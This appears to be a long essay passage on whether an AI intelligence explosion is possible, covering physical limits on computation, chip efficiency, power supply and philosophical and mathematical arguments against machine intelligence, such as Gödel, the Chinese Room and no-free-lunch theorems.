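The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that is enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites Nvidia's specification for the H100, a data-center chip launched in 2022. The chip performs 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have fractional parts. It uses 700 watts, so each FLOP takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. At that efficiency, 20 watts could power about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP a second.

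One such operation therefore uses as much energy as 250 million erasures at Landauer's limit. This comparison exaggerates the waste, because a single multiplication erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each step. If every switch erases one bit, the H100 uses roughly 500,000 times the minimum energy. Newer chips are more efficient, but they still use far more than the minimum.

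Landauer's limit also applies to the brain, which cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second unless it computes reversibly, and there is no reason to think it does. A gigawatt data center uses 50 million times as much power as a brain, so its limit is 50 million times higher.

### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast a physical system can change. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can tell two states apart with certainty only if they are "orthogonal". Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system needs at least h/(4E) seconds to reach an orthogonal state, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

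Their proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components, each with its own energy E_n and a share p_n of the total, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h)

and the two states are orthogonal when S is zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component and adding up the results gives

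Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

One joule therefore allows up to about 6 × 10^33 changes a second if the system flips back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that the maximum is half that, about 3 × 10^33 a second per joule, for a long computation, which has to keep moving to new states.

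The Bekenstein bound limits memory. Jacob Bekenstein derived it by thinking about black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Suppose someone drops an object into a black hole. If the object had too much entropy for its size and energy, the hole's area would grow too little to make up for the entropy that disappeared, and the second law of thermodynamics would fail. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can therefore hold at most

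I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere five centimetres in radius, counting all its mass as energy, the bound is about 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein did not define all the terms in his bound exactly. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), physicists widely accept a version that Casini proved, which limits how well a measurement inside a region can distinguish its contents from empty space. This is close to, but not quite, a cap on the information in a region. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) credits Longo with a rigorous proof of a related version.

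Lloyd combined such limits to describe the most powerful possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules, enough for 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second at 6 × 10^33 operations a second per joule. He estimated its memory at about 10^31 bits, far below the Bekenstein bound, by calculating the entropy of a litre of radiation with that energy.

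Nobody is going to build this machine, whose memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total output. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. Electromagnetic forces could drive about 10^15 operations a second on each nucleus, or 10^40 in total. That is 25 orders of magnitude more than an H100 performs, though Lloyd's operations act on single bits and are much simpler than an H100's. Lloyd points out that getting data in and out would be a serious problem. Reading 10^25 bits through one channel at a trillion bits a second would take about 300,000 years.

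Lloyd's number is also less certain than its four decimal places in the original paper imply. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum system that performs any number of logical operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states. Which step the machine has reached at any moment is very uncertain, but the order of the steps is fixed. In his basic design, longer computations run more slowly, but their energy needs fall faster than their speed, so there is no maximum speed per joule. Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. By contrast, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and derives limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower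 for serial computation.

Neither correction matters to anyone designing a computer. The Margolus–Levitin and Bekenstein bounds will not constrain any machine built with foreseeable technology. The speed of light already matters for chip design, and Landauer's limit might eventually matter for chips that erase information as they work, which nearly all chips do.

### The ceiling for silicon chips

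Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient ordinary silicon chips could become. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers, which some neural networks can use and which take less energy to process than more precise numbers. Nearly all the energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so they estimated the energy used by each separately.

For the transistors, they began with Landauer's limit and allowed 10 to 100 times more energy, because a switch that barely distinguishes 0 from 1 makes too many mistakes. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about 30 of them switch in each operation. A practical chip also needs circuits to control the multiplier, so they allowed for up to 3,000 switches. The energy for the wires depends on their length, their number, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. The voltage is about 0.7 volts today, and they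 thought it could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The typical result was a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations. That is 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency is a reasonable guess.

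| Running on 20 watts | Performance |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.8 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second |
| Silicon at the ceiling estimated by Ho and colleagues | 6 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second |
| Irreversible machine at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second |

The energy efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips AI developers mostly use, had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. But the ceiling applies only to digital chips that represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It doesn't apply to reversible circuits, optical connections or computing inside the memory itself. Nobody knows whether any of these will work well enough to replace ordinary chips, so the estimate describes the limit of one technology and is only weak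 evidence about what is physically possible.

### Moving data and waiting for signals

Computers use much of their energy moving numbers around. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Designers save much of this energy by fetching a number once and using it many times. This works well for neural networks because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers.

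Distance also limits a computer's speed. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres between ticks. In a data center a kilometre across, a signal needs at least 3.3 microseconds, or about 6,000 ticks, to get from one end to the other. This delay slows any calculation in which each step has to wait for a result from the far end of the building. The same problem would affect Lloyd's one-litre computer, where each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Large computers therefore work best on problems they can divide into parts that run at the same time.

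Signal delay does not give brains an advantage. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 10 centimetres. Light can cross a kilometre-wide data center about 300 times in that time.

### Electric power and the supply of chips

Developers were increasing the computation used to train leading models about fourfold a year, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

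Growth at that rate can't last. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it improves by about 29 percent a year, so quadrupling computation in a year requires about 3.1 times as much power. Starting from 946 megawatts, a single training cluster would in just over seven years need more than the world's present electricity supply, which averages roughly 3,500 gigawatts. Developers could delay that date only briefly by using less precise numbers or training for longer.

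In the next few years, though, the supply of power seems to depend more on money and permits than on physics. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) counted 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction in the autumn of 2026 and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It considered 2028 less certain, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But a US government project could run a 7.4-gigawatt cluster on gas-fired plants that companies already planned to install in 2027, at a cost of about $8 billion for the generating capacity.

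The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs did. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Training runs can grow faster than the supply for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips, but eventually their growth has to slow to the rate at which factories add to the supply. Even if AI made chip design much faster, the factories would still take years to build. This limit on chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms, although a shortage of compute might also slow the search for those algorithms.

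### Dettmers's case against AGI

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is an expert on running neural networks efficiently. In December 2025 he published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine that can do everything people can, including physical work. He accuses people who expect superintelligence of treating computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process.

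His case begins with memory. A chip has to move data to where it does the arithmetic, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic more than that of moving data, so memory now takes up nearly all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily make a chip with far more arithmetic units, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough.

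Dettmers says that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He thinks these are nearly exhausted, that better ways of connecting chips will run out in 2026 or 2027, and that the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, is already close to the physical optimum. He also argues that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply that growth cheaply, and without them he expected only one or two more years of progress from scaling up. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns, so it could fill gaps in what machines can do but could not start a runaway process.

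Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent. Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware, because the models then in use had been trained on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 new chips were only starting to have an effect.

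Fu's figures show limited room for improvement, since going from 20 percent to full use would yield a factor of five at most. Use is low partly because chips spend time waiting for data, as Dettmers points out. The two men disagree less about the physics than about how much good engineering can still achieve within its limits. They debated this in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu said that AI agents were already good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip does its arithmetic, which is a modest case of AI making AI more efficient. Dettmers is also enthusiastic about agents, and had written that month that they should produce more than 90 percent of code and text.

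Later figures count against the claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Dettmers could answer that this is another one-off gain, and Epoch expects the pace to slow. But one-off gains have kept coming, and we would need a reason to expect them to stop.

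Even if Dettmers is right about chips, his conclusion about AGI doesn't follow. The limits of today's chips would prevent machines of human ability only if those machines need more computation than the chips can provide, and Dettmers doesn't estimate how much they need. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics must allow the computation that human ability requires, though silicon may not be able to provide it affordably.

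His own account of human intelligence suggests the opposite. He argues that human brains are as large as they can be, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two brains if they were any bigger. If so, digestion limits human intelligence. Data centers don't have that limit, and the 60 gigawatts of them now under construction will use as much power as three billion human brains.

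Dettmers's argument about growth is stronger. Using the chips fully would multiply useful computation by up to five, bringing silicon to its estimated limit would multiply it by about 200, and building a ten-gigawatt data center would multiply it by about ten compared with Colossus 2. Together, these would allow about 10,000 times as much useful computation as the largest present data center. If computation grew fourfold a year, it would reach that limit in less than seven years, and an intelligence explosion would reach it sooner. Further progress would then have to come from better algorithms, a new kind of hardware or many more data centers. But a factor of 10,000 could be enough for Good's intelligence explosion, which needs only a large improvement. Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy because it assumes that intelligence can improve itself "without bound", which Good's explosion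 doesn't require.

### Whether thermodynamics limits learning

Thermodynamics limits the erasure of bits, so it might seem to limit how fast a machine can learn. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this idea to look for conditions that would rule out a finite-time singularity.

A data center with a fixed supply of power can erase only a fixed number of bits per second. If each unit of improvement in capability requires at least a certain number of erasures, then capability can grow only by a limited amount each second. It might keep growing forever, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time. That condition may not hold, however, because physics sets no minimum number of erasures for each improvement. A clever idea might double a system's capability with hardly any erasures.

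Thermodynamics sets only a tiny minimum on the energy needed for learning. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Writing them into a memory full of old data takes at least 5 × 10^-8 joules at room temperature, which an H100 uses in less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Finding the right values for the weights takes vastly more energy than storing them, but the amount depends on the training method. Bennett's result means that even this search requires no minimum energy in principle, except to erase errors and unwanted results.

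The way Jafari and colleagues measure capability is also a problem. They base it on how far a system's error on a set of tests exceeds the lowest possible error. If they have that minimum right, a perfect system has a finite score, and capability can't become infinite however much power the system gets. Their scale would then rule out a singularity regardless of the physics. It would not rule out an explosion, since a machine could very quickly reach a perfect score on every test and be far better than people at all of them.

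### How much intelligence computation buys

All of these limits are far above the human level, and no known law of nature stops a machine from exceeding that level. In terms of Nielsen's probabilities, physics gives no reason to set the chance of an explosion to zero, even if every bound is correct. Under the same laws, any explosion must end, because a finite amount of matter and energy can do only a finite amount of computing in a given time. It might end at a few thousand times today's computing power if people stay with silicon, or many orders of magnitude beyond that if they find something much better.

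Physics alone is not enough to predict what a machine could do with all that computation, because the same number of operations can produce very different results. For example, in 2024 Dettmers took a small model that scored about 0 percent on SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI system can fix reported software bugs. The model kept getting function names slightly wrong, so he added a search that matched each name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7 percent. It rose to 14 percent when he made sure the model's commands always ended correctly, and to 24 percent after further changes, while OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o scored 25 percent. None of these gains required a better chip. But they were easy, because the model could already fix some bugs and was failing for trivial reasons, so they do not show that such improvements could continue for long.

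Steeply diminishing returns are just as consistent with physics. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before, then 10,000 times as much computation yields only four more steps. Those four steps could lead to a slightly better research assistant or to a machine that outclasses every human scientist. The outcome depends on how much each step improves ability, and physical limits on energy and memory don't determine that.

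## Theorems and philosophical arguments that machines cannot match human thought

Physics allows machines far more powerful than brains, but a theorem could still show that they cannot match human thought, since no amount of energy lets a computer do what no program can do. Several mathematicians and philosophers believe they have found such an obstacle. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, list the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from those who don't, and consider the dispute more philosophical than technical.

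In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Human-level language might be uncomputable, meaning that no program can produce it, or intractable, meaning that any program would take impractically long. A suitable program might exist but be impossible to find by training on a realistic amount of data. Today's models might be the wrong kind of program, or language might not be a computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments are about training, even when they sound stronger. Such arguments don't rule out other ways of building a machine.

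In judging each of these arguments, it helps to ask whether it also proves that evolution could not have produced people, and whether machines have since done what it rules out. On the first question, Guerzhoy points out that a physical process on Earth did produce people. Anyone who thinks physical processes cannot do this in a reasonable time must therefore believe either that something exponentially unlikely happened here or that a standard assumption of computer science is false. The first option isn't absurd, because nobody exists to notice the planets where the unlikely event didn't happen. Evolution also had billions of years, so its success shows that producing human intelligence is physically possible but is little evidence that doing so is feasible.

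### What a computer can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after him and Alonzo Church, is the claim that such a machine can do every calculation a person could do by following definite instructions with pencil and paper. An ordinary computer can do whatever a Turing machine can, until it runs out of memory.

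None of these machines can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist. But people can't do this in general either. A short program can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one, and mathematicians have failed for over 250 years to determine whether it would ever stop.

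The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Most defences of machine intelligence rely on it: the brain is a physical system, so a computer can simulate it accurately, and the simulation would answer questions as the brain does, so some program matches human thought.

The thesis is a claim about nature, and nobody has proved it. The main evidence is that the known laws of physics seem to allow such simulations and that nobody has found a device that computes anything a Turing machine can't. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable later one, but their starting wave was irregular in a way that real waves apparently are not.

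Even if the thesis is true, people may not know how to find the right program, and the program may run too slowly to be useful. Defending the possibility of machine intelligence also doesn't require a thesis this strong. If brains did use some uncomputable physical process, engineers might be able to build a machine that used it too.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

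Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could list every theorem. Let F be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F doesn't prove it. If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So F doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.

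Lucas and Penrose apply this to a machine that is supposed to match a human mathematician:

1. Everything the machine would ever assert in mathematics forms a system F.
2. F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can see that F's sentence G is true.
4. The machine can't prove G.
5. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't.

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, as Hilary Putnam objected in 1960. But F is supposed to describe everything the mathematician could work out, and it might be billions of rules long. People are not known to reason consistently even about short lists of axioms. The great logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of principles that he took to be laws of logic. In 1902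 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose's second book contains a subtler version of the argument, in which the mathematician supposes "I am F" and reasons from there. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction Penrose derives comes from assuming that people can know their own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a computer.

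People have limits like the machine's. C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would have little consequence for an intelligence explosion. It would show that each machine cannot prove some truths that people can see, but a second machine with G as an extra axiom could prove G immediately. The first machine could still be better than every human at designing chips and training methods, and at nearly all of mathematics, where AI systems have already proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose thinks human cognition may be a kind of computation that Turing machines can't perform. Penrose looks for its basis in undiscovered physics,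 and his view is compatible with evolution because brains could have evolved to use that physics. He also accepts that people might one day build a device that uses it, although the device would not be a computer in the usual sense.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form, while thoughts are about something.

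The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His opponents then say that his memory would contain a second mind that understands Chinese, even though his own mind doesn't. The argument depends on whether a person can tell by introspection that no such second mind is present, and philosophers still disagree about that.

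An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether the machine understands anything. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's, so he concedes that machines can match human performance. If the questions were about chip design, the room would produce good chip designs, and engineers could use them to build a faster room. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by how well it performs intellectual activities, so a machine that understood nothing could qualify.

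Searle's argument sets no limit on what machines can do, so no achievement by a machine could refute it. It doesn't rule out evolution producing understanding either, because Searle thought that brains cause understanding through their biology. He thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers would understand too. If he is right, the consequences are moral, since a superintelligence that runs on ordinary chips might have no inner life.

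### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that computers cannot match human performance. They reason that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can produce an adequate mathematical model of a complex system. They define a complex system roughly as one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on its history, and changes the way its own parts interact. They think machine learning doesn't help, because a model trained on past behavior is reliable only if future behavior follows the same statistical pattern, and the patterns in a complex system's behavior change.

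They are right that nobody can predict such systems in detail, but a machine can perform as well as a person without predicting one, just as aeroplanes outfly birds though engineers built them without a model of a bird. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day three months from now, yet their models can generate a realistic day of Paris weather. Similarly, a machine can give a good answer to a question without knowing which of many good answers a particular person would have given.

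Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that evolution worked with living matter and that their argument applies only to computers. That reply is consistent, but it relies on the claim that computers can't do what nobody has modelled adequately, and results from the past few years count against that claim. In a 2019 paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that it was mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, and that machine learning could not be extended to do so. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to chat for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to adopt a persona. The judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. A five-minute chat is not dialogue in its full generality, so this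 result doesn't refute the strict claim. But a machine could do AI research without mastering dialogue in full, because much of that work consists of writing code and running tests.

### The proof that learning human behavior is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. But they argue that nobody can find the right program by training on data about people, and offer a proof.

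The argument involves an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data, consisting of pairs of situations and the behaviors people show in them, all written as strings of bits. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program of at most K bits whose behavior is human-like slightly more often than a random choice would be, and such a program is guaranteed to exist. "Slightly" means by at least 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation and d is some fixed number. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

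According to their theorem, no method can do this in time that grows only as a fixed power of n, so for large enough situations every method would need an astronomical amount of time or data. Like most results of this kind, the theorem assumes that certain well-studied problems have no fast solution, which nearly all experts believe.

The proof shows that Ingenia's method would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, someone receives a supply of examples, each a string of n bits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast method, she could feed it these examples as if they were human behavior and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable. By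 repeating this enough times, she could be confident of the answer. She would then have a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, which contradicts his proof.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems, however impressive they seem, are "decoys" whose errors cannot be kept small. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the examples in Hirahara's problem don't come from people. The proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Human behavior is only one such source, and it is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behavior very well and fail completely on Hirahara's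 examples, in which case the proof would not reach a contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof uses no facts about people, so if it were sound, the same steps would also prove that no computer can learn to classify photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. They would even prove that no computer can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than mid-grey.

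A defender could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as ciphers. Guerzhoy answers that learning becomes easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and that without them the task is unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behavior is learnable, and it might still be too hard to learn.

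The theorem also does badly on the two tests. Children learn to behave like the adults around them from far fewer words than a language model needs. Evolution gave their brains a head start, but the theorem covers every possible method, including those with a head start. If it applied to human behavior, it would be hard to explain how children learn it. Ingenia's target is also so low that machines seem to have passed it. Almost no random strings of letters are sensible replies to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly one time in a hundred would beat chance by a wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that success in small situations doesn't carry over to larger ones. But their theorem doesn't specify the size at which the difficulty begins. It describes what happens as situations grow without limit, and people only deal with situations of limited size.

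### No free lunch

*Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2021 survey, includes two "no free lunch" theorems, one about learning from labelled examples and one about searching for the best solution to a problem. David Wolpert published the first in 1996, and he and William Macready published the second in 1997. Some people take the theorems to show that general intelligence is impossible.

A small case shows how the first theorem works. Three bits can form eight different inputs, and there are 256 possible rules that give each input the answer 0 or 1. If a learner has seen the right answers for six inputs, four rules fit what it has seen, because each of the other two answers could be 0 or 1. Averaged over those four rules, any prediction about an unseen input is right half the time. The same holds for any number of bits, so averaged over all possible rules, no learning algorithm predicts the unseen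 answers better than guessing.

The theorem is correct, but its average gives equal weight to every possible rule, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. With 20-bit inputs there are 2^1,048,576 rules and fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one rule in 2^48,576 has a program that short. The real world is full of patterns with short descriptions. Guerzhoy similarly argues that a good model exists for any particular computable rule, and that in practice some network designs learn to recognise images easily because their built-in assumptions suit natural images.

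The theorems show that a learner needs assumptions that fit its surroundings. They don't rule out intelligent machines. If they did, they would rule out intelligent people too, since a brain is also a learner. Evolution is a search for organisms that reproduce well, and by the same reasoning it should have done no better than trying random strings of DNA. No AI system could make itself better at every conceivable problem, but an intelligence explosion only requires improvement at the problems that actually come up.

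### Chollet's case against an explosion

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that all intelligence is specialised. That claim raises the separate question of whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on the theorem and is more persuasive.

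Chollet argued that a person's capabilities depend on their body, their upbringing, and their civilisation's books, tools and institutions, as well as their brain. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely make exceptional discoveries, so he expected a better artificial brain on its own to achieve little. He also observed that no intelligent being has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself.

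Yudkowsky replied in December 2017 that the brain makes an enormous difference, since chimpanzees do not do science however rich their surroundings. Human surroundings are useful only to a brain that can exploit them, and an AI system could read the same books. Chollet's observation about designers is weak evidence, because every invention is unprecedented until someone makes it. Evolution also produced people, though it has no intelligence. In narrow fields, designers regularly build things that outperform them. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which its programmers could not have done themselves.

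Chollet's best argument is about science, which already improves itself because discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although far more people worked on it in the later period. He explained that the easy discoveries come first, large fields spend more effort on communication, and newcomers have more to learn. More generally, he thought that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

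Scientific discoveries, however, have hardly changed scientists' brains, and the number of scientists grows only as fast as people can train and pay them. If AI systems did the research, a discovery could improve the researchers and let more of them run on the same chips. Suppose each advance takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress then stays steady if each advance also doubles the researchers' output, and accelerates if it triples their output. Chollet gives good reasons to think the work gets harder, but he doesn't show that the work required would grow faster than the AI researchers' output.

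*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models one possible bottleneck, the time that experiments take. A researcher tests one hypothesis at a time, picking the most useful one with probability β and otherwise picking at random from a pool in which a fraction r are useful. The chance of a useful choice is β + (1 − β)r. If useful hypotheses are very rare, a perfect researcher with β = 1 progresses ten times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1. The advantage can't be larger, because each test takes as long for both. In simulations, the perfect researcher took 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each took a hundred.

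Luuk concludes that an explosion within days or weeks is implausible wherever progress depends on physical experiments, but accepts that purely digital research is much less constrained. The limit of ten follows from how he defines intelligence, since nobody can do better than always choosing the best option from a list. A more intelligent researcher might also think of better hypotheses, or design one test that settles several of them. Even research ten times as fast would be close to what many people mean by an explosion.

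### Zenil's limits on self-training

A different argument concerns training data. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) set out to prove that a language model trained on its own output must get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In his model, each new system trains on a mixture in which a share α is real data and the rest is the previous system's output. He assumed that a self-improving system would depend less and less on people, so α would shrink towards zero.

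A finite sample of the old system's output misses some rare items, so the new system never learns them. Small random errors also build up because there is too little real data to correct them.

The speed of this loss depends on the sample size. Diversity can be measured as the probability that two random outputs differ. If each new system copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous one, diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each round, on average. It halves in about 693 rounds with a sample of 1,000 outputs, and in about 693,000 rounds with a sample of a million. The loss is certain in the long run, but it could be too slow to matter.

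A shrinking share of real data doesn't always lead to collapse either. If sampling errors are ignored, each round multiplies the system's remaining error by 1 − α, where α is the share of real data in that round. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error approaches zero, because the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … does. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction over all rounds. Zenil has since revised the paper to reflect this and no longer claims that every self-training system collapses.

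He now argues that a system can't improve itself unless something independent of its own beliefs tests its ideas. The test could be a proof checker, a measurement of how fast a program runs, a laboratory experiment or the rules of a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The first version of the paper treated such cases as exceptions, because no perfect test exists for open-ended subjects. The revised version counts them as genuine self-improvement.

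Zenil illustrates the argument with small experiments in which a learner must work out which short program produced a string of bits. A learner trained only on its own predictions was 54 percent accurate on the rest of the string and identified the right program 2 percent of the time. With independent checks of randomly chosen predictions, these figures rose to 99 percent and 87.5 percent. When the learner chose which predictions to check, it reached 100 percent on both, in fewer rounds. All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so that agreement could not be used to tell which ones were improving.

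This version of the argument is consistent with evolution, in which natural selection tested every design. It also permits an intelligence explosion, as long as AI researchers can check their ideas. Much of AI research is easy to check, since researchers can measure whether code runs faster or whether a new training method reduces a model's errors on data it has never seen. Judgment about which research to pursue is harder to check. If AI systems increasingly evaluate each other, they may also share the same mistakes. Zenil tested a panel of language models and found that their prediction errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models (0.47) than between families (0.29). He chose this comparison after an earlier one had found no difference, so the result is only a tentative reason to doubt that a model can independently check others in its family.

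## Evidence from the human brain

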